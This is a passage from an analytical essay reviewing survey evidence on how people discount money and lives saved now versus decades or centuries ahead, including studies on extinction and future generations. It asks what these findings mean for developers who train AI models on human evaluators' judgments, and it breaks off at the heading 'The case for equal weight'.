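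A falling discount rate can also be rational. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, cites an explanation that Peter Sozou published in 1998, based on uncertainty about how risky it is to wait. Suppose a person has no time preference and thinks a promised payment is equally likely to be completely safe or to have a 50% chance of falling through each year. The chance that the promise still holds is 75% after one year and about 50% after ten. The first year of waiting reduces the payment's expected value by a quarter, but the tenth reduces it by only about 0.1%, because a promise that still holds after nine years is almost certainly safe.

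This person prefers $100 now to $120 in a year because, after allowing for the risk, the $120 is worth only $90. They also prefer $120 in ten years to $100 in nine, because after allowing for the risk those are worth $60 and $50. These choices resemble the reversal produced by the hyperbolic formula, but if the promise still holds nine years from now, the person will have good reason to trust it and will wait for the $120 as planned.

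The hyperbola can arise this way. If the yearly risk follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that a promise survives to time t is exactly 1 / (1 + kt).

But uncertainty can't explain everything. If it were the only reason people ask for $20 in a month to give up $15 now, they would have to expect a 25% chance of not being paid within the month. It also doesn't explain why anyone would hurry to pay a fine, since the chance that the fine will lapse is a reason to wait. As Bröder and Krauß point out, the effect of dates is also hard to reconcile with rational principles, because a payment is equally risky however the question describes its timing.

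### Does a falling rate mean that people change their minds?

In most experiments on preference reversals, participants answer all the questions on one day. Suppose someone prefers $100 now to $110 next week, but prefers $110 in five weeks to $100 in four. These choices imply a discount rate that falls with delay. Researchers then assume that this person will switch to the $100 when the four weeks are up.

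Halevy shows that the assumption needs an extra premise. He distinguishes time consistency from stationarity and time invariance. Stationarity means that delaying both payments by the same amount leaves today's ranking unchanged. Time invariance means that the person weighs delays the same way whenever someone asks. Any two of the three properties imply the third, so a same-day test of stationarity shows whether someone is time-consistent only if how they weigh delays doesn't change.

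To find out how often people's choices change over time, Halevy gave economics students choices between $100 and slightly different amounts a week later. They first chose between payment that day and in one week, and between payment in four weeks and in five. Four weeks later, they chose again between payment that day and in one week. Of 117 students, 48% were time-consistent, or almost 60% ignoring differences of a dollar.

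The same-day test was a poor guide to which students would change their minds. It flagged 15 who didn't and missed 25 who did, so it was wrong about 40 of the 117, or about a third. Of the 61 who changed their minds, 37 became less patient and 24 became more patient, a split that could easily be chance. Halevy suspects that some students had run short of cash, since many of those whose patience changed had taken every immediate payment on at least one of the lists.

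The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none, so a same-day reversal may not be a fault. Yet a same-day test is the only practical one for judgments about very long horizons, and it was unreliable over just four weeks in Halevy's experiment.

### From private impatience to public policy

Very little of this evidence covers horizons close to a century. Cheung notes that experiments with real payments rarely use delays of more than a year, while hypothetical ones sometimes use delays of up to 25 years. The longest horizon in the review by Frederick and colleagues is 57 years, from a study of how people value years of life that found discount rates of 0% to 3%. Extending the rates from money questions to a century gives absurd results. At Thaler's ten-year rate of 19%, a dollar today would be worth as much as $178 million in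 100 years.

A bigger problem is that people answering a question about 2126 won't be waiting for a reward of their own. Impatience about their own money could still affect how they judge policies with distant benefits, but the evidence for this is weak.

Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, asked Americans about a reform that would impose costs now to prevent a crisis in Social Security, the public pension system. Some read that the crisis would otherwise come in five years, and others in 40. According to a summary on the political science site Good Authority, support was nearly 20% higher among those who read the five-year version.

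So people discounted the later benefit mostly because they doubted it would arrive. They were unsure whether the policy would work over such a long period or whether politicians would leave the money alone. Jacobs and Matthews found little sign that impatience played a part, although they measured it indirectly, through characteristics that other studies had linked to it. These respondents resemble the evaluator who chose programme A because they feared a later government would abandon B.

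Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring time preferences in large surveys*, measured patience more directly by having Americans divide sums of money between earlier and later dates. People with above-average patience were 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to choose level payments for repairs to local water pipes over payments that started low and rose later. But measured patience did not predict support for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, removing carbon from the air, reducing public debt or investing in people's skills.

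People's own ratings of their patience did predict support for such policies. But they also predicted support for paid maternity leave, which Bechtel and colleagues had included as a check because its benefits are not especially delayed. The ratings may therefore reflect a wish to give admirable answers. But noise in the direct measure could be hiding a real link. In a follow-up survey, only 40% of people correctly answered all four questions about how the task worked.

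Other studies have found a connection. *Valuing the Future* (2024) calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which more patient people supported larger investments in disaster preparedness. Its own four-year study of 9,500 Americans found that becoming a parent raised support for climate action by 4.3 percentage points, though only 187 of them became parents during the study. Two further experiments suggested that thinking about children makes people value the future more. Valuing the future includes a sense of responsibility to later generations, which a choice between $100 sooner and $120 later doesn't measure. A developer therefore can't infer how evaluators would judge outcomes in 2126 from how they handle their own money, and would have to ask them directly about other people's lives.

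## How do people weigh lives saved now against lives saved a century from now?

The choice between programmes A and B is similar to one that economists put to the American public in the early 1990s, during a legal fight over asbestos. The US Environmental Protection Agency had banned a range of asbestos products. It counted every life the ban would save equally, however far off, but discounted the ban's future costs. A federal court overturned the ban in 1991, partly because of this mismatch, according to a 1992 article from Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute.

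Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, tested whether the public would discount lives too. They surveyed about 3,000 households by telephone, and about 2,600 of them answered questions about timing. A typical respondent heard that pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people in 25 years, and that the government could afford only one of two equally expensive programmes, one to save the 100 now and the other to save the 200 later. Other respondents faced a similar choice with a delay of 5, 10, 50 or 100 years.

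Interviewers then offered a second choice. They usually raised the number of future lives for anyone who had chosen the present and lowered it for anyone who had chosen the future. The two answers bound a person's discount rate. Someone who would choose saving 100 lives now over 200 in a century, but 1,000 in a century over 100 now, has a rate between 0.69% and 2.3% a year.

The team deliberately kept the programmes vague. In written pretests, they had described real options, such as burning or burying hazardous waste. People reacted to the incinerator instead of the numbers, and were no more likely to choose the future programme when it saved more lives. This is a bad sign for AI training, because questions about the distant future will usually concern something specific, like a waste repository.

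### One life today for 44 in a century

The median respondent treated one life saved today as equal to 2.3 lives in five years, about 6 in 25 years and about 44 in 100 years. Under exponential discounting, these ratios imply yearly rates of about 17% over five years, 7% over 25 years and 3.8% over a century. (The paper's introduction pairs the 44 lives with a rate of 3.4%, but that is the mean of a distribution fitted to the answers. A rate of 3.4% would make one life today equal to only 30 in a century.)

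The discount rate for lives falls as the delay grows, as it does for money. The value people place on saving a life drops by more than half over the first five years of delay. Over the 50 years from 2076 to 2126, it would drop by three-quarters of what remains, because the median ratio rises from 11 at 50 years to 44 at 100.

Weights like these can lead to time-inconsistent choices. Suppose one programme saves 100 lives in 50 years and another saves 600 lives in 100 years. Today the first is worth about 9 present lives (100 / 11) and the second about 14 (600 / 44), so people would choose the second. Fifty years later, the choice is between 100 lives at once and 600 lives after a 50-year wait. If people then weigh delay as the median respondent did in 1991, the 600 lives are worth only about 55 immediate ones (600 / 11), and they would choose the first programme. They might weigh delay differently,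 though, as Halevy's students often did after just four weeks.

The medians also hide wide disagreement. When asked to choose between saving 100 lives now and 7,000 lives in a century, 47% of respondents chose the 100, which implies a discount rate above 4.2% a year. About 10% chose the future programme even when it saved fewer people than the present one, which implies a negative discount rate. The reason they gave most often was a moral responsibility toward future generations. Cropper and colleagues add that some of them may have thought the government was already doing too little for the future, which would make extra help for future generations more valuable.

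Self-interest may account for some of the discounting, since most respondents could benefit from a programme that saves lives now and none could expect to benefit from one that starts in a century. At delays of 25 years or more, an extra ten years of age raised a respondent's discount rate by about 0.7 percentage points, and having children under 18 at home raised it by about 1.5 points. Parents may want to protect their children while they are young. But the 40% of respondents who said, when asked, that they had considered the effect on themselves or their families were not significantly more likely to choose the programme that saves lives now.

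Discount rates for lives were also close to discount rates for money. Over five years, the median rates were 17% for lives and 20% for money, and people who always took $10,000 now over a larger sum later discounted lives more steeply. This is stronger evidence of a link between private impatience and public choices than Bechtel and colleagues found, although here both sets of answers came from the same interview. At the shortest delays, people who answered the money questions first discounted lives at about 37%, compared with 30% for people who started with lives. Thinking about money may have led some of them to treat lives the same way.

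### Different questions, different rates

Other surveys also found that the discount rate falls over longer horizons, but the rates themselves differed. In *The discounting of lives saved in future generations*, Johannesson and Johansson (1996) asked 850 Swedes to choose between saving lives now and saving lives in the future. They estimated yearly discount rates of 25% over 20 years, 12% over 50 and 8% over 100. Over a century, one present life is equivalent to 44 future lives at a rate of 3.8% and about 3,000 at 8%.

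The same two economists later surveyed about 1,700 people by telephone. One group weighed 100 lives today against a varying number of future lives, and the other weighed 100 future lives against a varying number today. Which number was fixed had a major effect on the trade-off, though it should have made no difference if people had a fixed exchange rate between present and future lives.

*Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (Frederick, 2003) compared seven elicitation methods in a survey of 401 people. Many of the methods showed no preference for the current generation. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd, 2021) describes several of the results.

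When respondents compared a death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, 64% called them equally bad. But when respondents filled in how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to be as good as one saving 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year (ln 3.24 / 100). If the people who called the deaths equally bad had applied that view to the second question, the median would have been 100. Assuming similar people answered both questions, at least 14% must have called the deaths equally bad and still required more than three future lives for each present one.

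Another question offered a choice between saving 55people now and 105 in 25 years, or 100 now and 50 in 25 years. The second programme was chosen by 54% of respondents, who thereby favoured 45 extra lives now over 55 extra lives later, which implies a discount rate above 0.8% a year. In the American survey, 68% had preferred saving 100 lives now to 200 in 25 years, which implies a rate above 2.8%. Anyone with a rate that high should also have chosen the second programme, so people seem to have discounted less when answering Frederick's question, unless his respondents were a more patient group.

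Frederick also asked people to choose between saving 300 lives in their own generation and saving 100 in each of three generations: their own, their children's and their grandchildren's. Both options save 300 people, so anyone who discounts later lives even slightly, and cares only about the number saved, should choose to save all 300 in their own generation. But 80% chose to save 100 in each generation.

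| Study and type of question | Delay | Future lives equal to one present life | Discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropper and colleagues, choice | 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| | 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| | 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| | 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| | 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |
| Johannesson and Johansson, choice | 20 years | about 150 | 25% |
| | 50 years | about 400 | 12% |
| | 100 years | about 3,000 | 8% |
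| Frederick, fill in the number | 100 years | 3.2 | 1.2% |
| Frederick, compare two deaths | 100 years | 1 (for 64% of people) | 0% |
| Frederick, lives at both dates | 25 years | more than 1.2 (for 54%) | above 0.8% |
| Frederick, three generations | no date given | 1 or fewer (for 80%) | 0% or lower |

These differences can change whether programme B, which saves 200 lives 100 years from now, is better than programme A. B is worth about 5 present lives at the American median and 62 at Frederick's median of 324, both well below programme A's 100. For someone who really counts the two deaths as equally bad, B is worth 200 present lives and is the better programme.

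### Generations instead of dates

In *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017) adapted Frederick's three-generation question for a much larger British survey, with a national sample of nearly 10,000 adults. In one version, interviewers showed people three health policies that would each save 6 million lives. The first would save 3 million people in the respondent's own generation, 2 million in their children's and 1 million in their grandchildren's. The second would save nobody in the respondent's generation and 3 million in each of the other two. The third would save 2 million in each generation.

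Only 13% chose the policy that favoured their own generation, while 54% chose equal shares and 26% chose the policy that left their own generation out. The team worried that people had picked equal shares simply because it looked fair, so in later months they replaced that option with a policy that saved 1 million, 2 million and 3 million lives in the three generations. Support for the own-generation policy rose to 23%, but 51% chose the replacement. The team also asked about flood defences, in case people were responding to the emotional pull of saving their grandchildren's lives. Support for the own-generation policy was higher there, but still only 29% and 32% in the two versions.

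Graham and colleagues conclude that most people want policies that benefit later generations at least as much as their own. But support for the third policy hardly changed when its contents did, going from 54% to 51% for lives and staying at 40% for floods. In both versions, its benefit to the respondent's own generation fell between those of the other two policies. Some people may have chosen it just because it was the middle option.

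Asking about generations also doesn't specify when lives would be saved. Many respondents' children and grandchildren were already alive, and the policies would start the following year and run for 30 years. Someone who chose to save lives in their grandchildren's generation may have wanted to save young people, not necessarily people in the future. The preference for saving young people can be strong. When Cropper and colleagues asked about saving people of different ages immediately, the median respondent treated saving one 20-year-old as equal to saving seven or eight 60-year-olds.

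People also like to spread lives saved evenly over time when the choice isn't between generations. In *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time* (Guyse, Keller and Huynh, 2020), 101 American students rated different ways of saving 24 lives over three years, such as all in the first year, all in the last, or eight a year. They tended to favour the even spread. Fairness to future generations can't explain that preference, so the 80% in Frederick's study and the 54% in Britain may partly reflect the same preference for evenness.

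When questions do state a delay, the delay seems to matter much more than which generation is affected. In *Time preferences for the very long term*, Chapman (2001) found lower discount rates for delays of 30 to 900 years than for delays of 1 to 30 years. When the delay was the same, people discounted outcomes for future generations about as much as outcomes for their own. The rates were also similar for lives, health and money, and for beneficiaries who were close to the respondent and those who were distant. These results make it less likely that people in the British survey favoured later generations out of affection for their own descendants. They also suggest that people have a general habit of discounting delayed outcomes of any kind, including lives.

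### Why do the answers disagree?

People could choose 100 lives now over thousands later for at least three reasons. They may doubt that the future lives will really be saved, they may be influenced by cues in the question, or they may have no fixed view of how much future lives count and form one on the spot. A developer who wanted to train on the answers would need to respond differently in each case.

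Many people who chose to save lives now doubted the future benefit of the alternative. In the Maryland part of the American research, *Discounting Human Lives* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1991) asked people who had chosen the present twice to pick a reason from a list, and 47% expected something else to save the future lives anyway. In the Washington area, where people answered in their own words, about 31% of those who always chose the present expected technological progress to save people in the future, and 15% said the future was uncertain. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, which sounds more like a real preference for the present.

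Doubt about whether the programme will work would have to be extreme to explain these answers on its own. A person who values all lives equally should ask for 44 future lives in exchange for one only if they think the programme has about a 2% chance of working. The 47% who turned down 7,000 lives in a century would have to put the chance below 1.4%. Expecting a cure is a better explanation, because if better medicine will save those people anyway, the programme adds nothing, no matter how many lives it is meant to save.

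Cropper and colleagues recalculated the rates without the respondents who gave this reason. The average fell from about 8% to 6.5% over 25 years, and from about 3% to 2.7% over a century. This drop may overstate the role of doubt, because everyone removed had twice chosen to save lives now, and removing such people lowers the average whatever their reason. It may also understate it, because respondents could pick only one reason from the list, so others may have shared the doubt.

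Frederick's question about two deaths avoids most of this problem because it describes deaths that happen rather than a programme that could fail. Most people gave the two deaths the same weight. Doubt that a programme would work would explain why the same survey found discounting when the question involved one. A 1.2% yearly risk of failure is enough to produce the median answer of 324 without any time preference.

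In an experiment described in Nautilus' *Yes, We Can Care About People Who Don't Exist Yet*, the researchers Coleman and DeSteno let participants split $20 between themselves and an anti-pollution group, and promised to carry out the decisions of five people picked at random. Participants gave less if they had read that the money would help people 200 years from now instead of people alive today. Even with real money at stake, the result doesn't show whether they cared less about the distant beneficiaries or doubted that a donation could help anybody after 200 years.

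Lloyd reports that Frederick himself thought offering people a choice between fewer lives now and more lives later could lead them to assume that future lives are supposed to count for less. Asking people to fill in a number has a similar problem. Someone who thinks all lives count equally should write 100, but may wonder why a researcher would ask such an easy question. Answers also changed when people were asked about money first and when the other side of the comparison was held fixed, which shows that the way a question is posed can affect the answer.

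A question can also hint that present and future lives should count equally. Asking about three generations encourages people to be fair, and few people want to tell an interviewer that a death matters less because it is later. Some of the 64% who called the two deaths equally bad may have given the answer they thought respectable. Or they may have meant it and still think that a government should prevent the nearer death first, as Lloyd argues. But hints alone don't explain why one format produced a ratio of 44 and another a ratio of 3.2, since both hint that future lives count for less. The number of lives offered may matter here, as the amount did with money, since the American choices went up to 7,000 lives.

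The best evidence that people hold no fixed weight for future lives is how they responded to large numbers. In the Washington survey, 44% chose to save 100 lives now whether the alternative was saving 1,000 lives in 50 years or 15,000. Taken literally, this would mean that almost nobody had a discount rate between 4.6% and 10% a year, yet the team's estimate of the average rate for this delay, 6.8%, falls in the middle of that range. These respondents probably ignored the number of future lives once it was large.

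Some of the people who ignored the number of lives saved may have had a firm reason. Someone who is sure that technology will save everyone, or who thinks the living always come first, doesn't need to consider the number. In the national survey, 12% of people offered a ten-year delay said they would not choose the future programme however many lives it saved. These people would easily pass a consistency test, but a discount formula can't describe their views because they have no exchange rate between present and future lives.

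Respondents weren't answering at random, though. Across delays of 5, 10, 25 and 100 years, groups were more likely to choose the future lives when there were more of them and less likely to when the delay was longer, even though each group saw only its own version of the question. Converse's non-attitudes would not produce such a consistent pattern, but constructed preferences could, because people who make up an answer on the spot still notice that 4,000 is a lot of lives and that 100 years is a long time. They would then rank the options sensibly within each question format, but their exchange rate between present and future lives would change from one format to another.

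The question format seems to matter less when the outcome is closer and more familiar. *The estimation of marginal time preference in a UK-wide sample (TEMPUS) project* (Cairns and van der Pol, 2000) reports on questionnaires sent to 5,120 British adults about non-fatal illness, either their own or other people's. Among people who filled in an answer, the median discount rate was 6.1% for their own health and 6.2% for others'. Among those who chose between options 5, 8 or 13 years away, the medians ranged from 3.8% to 6.4%. The comparison with lives saved a century from now is loose, because the people who replied weren't representative of the country and ill health is not the same as death. Still, over a decade, discount rates this close would give exchange rates within a factor of about 1.3 of each other. For lives saved in 100 years, the exchange rates from the American choices and Frederick's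 matching question differ by a factor of nearly 14.

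## What do surveys about the far future and human extinction measure?

Choosing between programmes A and B means giving up some lives to save others. Many surveys about the far future instead ask whether future generations matter, which requires no such trade-off. People tend to agree that future generations matter, even when they also agree that people alive today should come first.

SoGive, a charity analysis group, commissioned the research organisation Rethink Priorities to survey 502 people in Britain. Respondents rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 4.63 for the statement that unborn generations are as morally important as people already alive, and 5.02 for the statement that we should give moral priority to people in need now over people not yet born. Respondents tended to agree with both statements, and very few disagreed with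 both.

One likely cause is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement that sounds reasonable. The usual check is to add an opposing statement, as this survey did. However, these two statements don't strictly contradict each other. Someone can value a life in 2526 as much as a life today and still choose to help people in need now first, because help meant for people 500 years from now may never reach them.

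The survey also asked whether it is morally better to save one person today or some number of people 500 years from now. SoGive classed 218 respondents as broadly favouring the future, because they would save 1,000 future people over one present person. It classed 91 as favouring the present, because they would save the present person instead. The other 193 fell between these groups or gave answers that SoGive couldn't interpret.

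The trade-offs seem to favour the future, while the statements favour the present. Much of the contrast comes from weighing 1,000 future lives against one present life. Under exponential discounting, anyone with a discount rate below about 1.4% a year (ln 1,000 / 500) would save the 1,000 future people. A person with a rate of 1% would count as favouring the future, despite giving a life 500 years away less than a hundredth of the weight of a present one. The same person would choose programme A over programme B. When the survey offered one life against one life, 240 people chose the present person and 18 chose the future one.

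Surveys about human extinction have a similar problem. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) reports that 62.7% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

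Some of the first group also gave estimates that conflict with their agreement that preventing extinction should be the top priority. They estimated the chance of extinction in the next 100 years (median 5%) and said how high the chance would have to be for prevention to become the top priority (median 30%). For 71.4%, the required chance was higher than their estimate, which implies that preventing extinction should not be the top priority yet. Since 62.7% had agreed that it should be, at least 34% of the group must have taken both positions.

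### Is extinction uniquely bad?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied what people think is bad about extinction, sampling 2,507 people from the British and American public and British students. They first asked 183 Americans whether extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. On average, these respondents also thought that funding work to prevent extinction was more important than funding areas such as education and healthcare, although both placed well above it in the later ranking.

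The main experiments adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

If only deaths matter, the first difference is four times as large as the second. In a world of 8 billion people, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. But humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe, so someone who also cares about the people who could live later may find the second difference far greater. Schubert and colleagues say that people who hold this view find extinction uniquely bad. Parfit held this view and predicted that most people would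 not.

He was right about the public, as the first row of the table shows. When other participants saw altered versions of the question, the share who found extinction uniquely bad changed a great deal.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
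| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The shares leave out everyone who ranked the three outcomes in a different order, about a third of the students who saw the original version. Some of them may have thought extinction would be better than leaving a fifth of humanity to live in the ruins.

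The zebra and sterilisation versions tested whether people were focusing on the victims. Both made it easier to think about the survival of the species, and in Britain they roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. In the United States, the sterilisation version's effect was small enough to be due to chance.

Of these changes, the reminder is the closest to a framing effect, because the three outcomes stayed the same. Participants were asked to consider long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but not from losing everyone. This may have been new information for some, and a person who had assumed that civilisation would never recover from the smaller catastrophe had less reason to see a large gap between it and extinction. But the reminder also directed attention to the long-term consequences, and nobody got an equally prominent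 reminder of the 6.4 billion deaths in the smaller catastrophe.

The last version changed the scenario so that, if anyone survived, humanity would eventually live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. People who found extinction uniquely bad only under that condition weren't being inconsistent, because extinction would then destroy more of value. In the survey of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future also tended to judge extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.51). Answers to the original question therefore depend partly on how good respondents expect the future to be, which the question doesn't specify.

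People who had made extinction risk their main cause mostly found extinction uniquely bad in both versions. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through groups on extinction risk and a newsletter for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Their answers were steady, like those of the voters in Converse's data who cared about an issue. But people may join such groups because they already hold this view, so the result doesn't show where reflection would lead everybody else.

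### Does a larger population make the world better?

Losing future generations is as great a loss as Parfit had in mind only if it is good for happy people to come into existence. The 183 Americans were close to neutral on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, averaging 4.45 on a seven-point scale. Those who said it does were somewhat more likely to call extinction bad.

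Lucius Caviola and three colleagues examined these intuitions more closely in nine experiments, reported in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022). Participants generally thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. They preferred populations with more total happiness but also those with higher average happiness, and these two preferences can conflict.

Suppose a million people live miserable lives, each worth −10, and another million join them whose lives are each worth −6. The average improves from −10 to −8, but the total falls from −10 million to −16 million. Participants tended to prefer adding the new people in such cases. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, their preference for the population with the better total grew stronger. An evaluator's first answer about the size of a future population may therefore differ from the one they would give after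 a little thought.

### Seven centuries of concern, or last place?

The findings of two papers seem to conflict on how much people care about future generations. *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2026) found that Americans' moral concern extends roughly 28 generations, or 700 years, into the future. *Future generations hold the lowest moral standing* (2026) found that people care less about future generations than about groups alive today that receive little concern.

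For the first result, 499 people sorted the present generation and the next 50, each spanning 25 years, into four zones: an inner circle of moral concern, an outer circle, the fringes, and outside. A person's score was the last generation they did not place outside, so even a generation in the fringes counted as receiving some concern.

The average of 28 is also far from most participants' answers. The standard deviation was 21, whereas answers spread evenly from 0 to 50 would give about 14. The highest possible standard deviation with this average is about 25, which would require everyone to answer either 0 or 50. Many people must therefore have stopped caring almost at once or kept caring to the end of the list.

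The same people also said how many generations society and elected officials should consider when making decisions. Their answers averaged 17 for society and 16 for elected officials, on a scale that stopped at 50. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope*, had asked almost the same questions without an upper limit, and the averages were only about 11 and 9, despite an introduction calling the protection of future generations a universal value, which should have raised the answers. The samples were different, but a scale that runs to 50 probably makes 17 look moderate, just as the range of amounts on offer shaped people's answers about money. Law and colleagues say it is still unclear whether people mean these numbers literally.

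*Future generations hold the lowest moral standing* reports 15 studies that compared future generations with present-day outgroups, animals and plants. Future generations came last whether participants could give concern freely or had to divide a fixed amount. This is consistent with the 700-year figure, because someone can place people in 2700 at the fringes of their concern while caring more about every group alive today.

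The April result matches an experiment in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025), in which Americans divided 100 points of moral concern among a list of groups. They gave about 66 to family, friends and acquaintances, 15 to animals and plants, and 11 to strangers and people in need, which left fewer than 9 for all future generations. The list had four entries for people close to the respondent and only two for future generations, so the totals may partly reflect the number of entries. But future generations also received the least per entry, at no more than 4.4 points.

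Agreement scales give more favorable results. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) developed an inventory that the group called the Longtermism Beliefs Scale in earlier papers. Longtermism is the view that protecting people in the far future is a moral priority. Respondents rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with seven statements about future generations. They rate each statement four times, for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now, and must first assume that humanity will survive that long.

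The researchers classify people as impartial between generations if their average score is above 75 for the nearest date and doesn't drop for later dates. About 20% of people qualify in most of their American samples. Someone who sets every slider to 90 without much thought would also qualify. The inventory never compares future people with present ones, which may be why future generations came last even among people who qualified.

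High scorers donate more to future-oriented causes, so the inventory measures something real. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* reports that they also show more concern for present-day outgroups, which could reflect broad compassion or simply a readiness to give high ratings.

In European surveys from 1988 and 2008, the share of people who cited future generations as a reason to protect the environment varied even more widely, from 25% to 79%, according to *Responsibility to future generations*. Interviewers in one survey noted whether people mentioned future generations unprompted, while another survey had people pick reasons from a checklist that included them. The countries and dates also differed, but the question format probably explains some of the gap, since ticking a box is much easier than raising the subject.

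### How easily do the answers move?

A few minutes of reading and writing can extend the concern people report for the future by centuries. In the last of Law and colleagues' experiments on seventh-generation stewardship, which together involved 3,876 people, about half of some 1,000 participants completed a short exercise. They imagined breaking a glass bottle on a hiking trail as a child approached, considered whether it mattered if the child would cut herself in a week, a decade or a century, and then read the answer, "No. Harm is harm, whenever it occurs." They also read that people are connected across time and that the living have a duty to those who come later, and wrote briefly about what they could do to help. Reported concern extended 250 years without the exercise and 1,000 years with it.

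The fourfold increase makes the effect sound larger than it was. Average concern rose by only about a third of a standard deviation. Concern declines slowly across distant generations, so a small rise can add hundreds of years to the time before it drops below a threshold.

The effects were smaller still when participants had to weigh future people against present ones. *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion* tested the bottle exercise and a second one, in which participants imagined leading a government committee for future generations and wrote a speech. Both raised concern for future generations by about a quarter of a standard deviation when participants didn't have to take concern away from anyone else. When they did have to, in a follow-up with about 5,600 people in five countries, the bottle exercise moved just one point in 100 to future generations, mostly from family and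 friends.

In both exercises, people are told the desired conclusion and then asked whether they hold it. Law and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have given the answer they thought was expected. People also seem to have dropped out of the speech-writing task more often, and those who finished it may already have been more sympathetic. Nobody has tested whether the changes last.

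Coleman and DeSteno (2024), in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, changed people's answers without giving them an argument. In one experiment, 672 people read about a woman who falls ill on a walk and struggles to breathe. The story was set in 2023 for half of them and in 2048 for the rest. The two groups expected her to suffer about equally, but the 2048 group felt less distress.

Everyone then rated how much they agreed that people born 25, 50 and 100 years from now should count equally with people alive today. The average was 3.81 out of 7 after the present-day story and 4.33 after the future one. Changing the year in a story about a stranger moved the average from mild disagreement to mild agreement. Both groups still leaned towards treating three patients now rather than 300 in 50 years.

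In another experiment, imagining a future person's suffering more vividly narrowed the gap in distress. Coleman told Nautilus that making other people's well-being vivid is one way to increase care for future generations. A developer collecting judgments could therefore get different answers from a detailed description of life in 2126 than from a plain one.

Some answers are harder to change. In one experiment by Coleman and colleagues, people considered a threat to a city of a million before considering extinction. This lowered the median probability of extinction at which they would make preventing it the top priority, from 20% to 9.5%. But it didn't change how they ranked extinction against issues such as healthcare. In another experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, and the researchers told them to apply the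 method, but their priorities didn't change either.

These priorities may be less fixed than they look. On a scale from −3 (favour the current issue) to +3 (favour preventing extinction), people who received no intervention averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, a gap much larger than the effect of either intervention. People in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would kill everyone if it happened, while people in the second had started by estimating how likely extinction was. The order of the questions may explain the gap, though the samples may also have differed.

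### No settled view, or something overlooked?

People's answers may shift this much because they have no settled view about the far future and construct their preferences when asked. Schubert leans toward this explanation in a blog post about the extinction study. He calls people's views relatively unstable and suggests that the questions are hard and that most people haven't thought much about them.

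The other explanation, suggested in the paper itself, is that people are responding to relevant considerations they had overlooked. In both public samples, people who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. If this explanation is right, the 50% who held that view after the reminder are a better guide to what people think than the 23% who held it without one.

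The evidence supports each explanation for different kinds of answer. People who were told that the future would be wonderful changed their judgment of extinction in the direction the new facts warranted. People asked to reflect on population size moved towards the better total, even though the prompt gave no argument for either side. But the upper limit of a scale gives no reason to care about more generations, and a date in a story gives only a weak reason to value future lives equally. Numbers such as 28 generations seem especially likely to be made up on the spot.

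The prompts about extinction and future generations can't settle the matter, because almost all of them pushed people towards caring more about the future. A better test would also use prompts that push the other way. Suppose one group reads the reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people, and another reads an equally forceful account of what 6.4 billion deaths would mean. Half of the first group call extinction uniquely bad, but only 10% of the second group do. Each group then reads the other text.

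If people have no settled view, their answers should follow whichever text they read last, and the two groups will roughly swap positions. If they are weighing considerations they had missed, the order shouldn't matter, and both groups should end up at about the same figure, perhaps 40%. A third group could read an unrelated text of similar length, which shouldn't change their answers.

Researchers would also need to ask the same people again a month later, in a different format and without the texts. If the new answers came from considerations that people had understood and accepted, most people should give the same answers again. Researchers would have to compare each person's answers, since the overall share could stay at 40% even if many people switched in both directions.

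## Is giving distant people less weight a mistake or a value?

An evaluator who has heard every argument and gives the same answer in every format, and again a month later, could still be wrong. The evaluator who chose programme A, which saves 100 lives now, over programme B, which saves 200 in a century, did so because of a pure time preference of 1% a year. If that preference is a mistake, a developer should correct it before training a model on it, as they would correct bad arithmetic, but if it is a value, the model should learn it, or at least learn that some people hold it.

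Preference data look the same whether people give distant people less weight by mistake or because of their values. A developer who trains on the data unchanged in effect treats the lower weight as a value, while one who adjusts the data treats it as a mistake, and either choice needs an argument from outside the data.

### The case for equal weight

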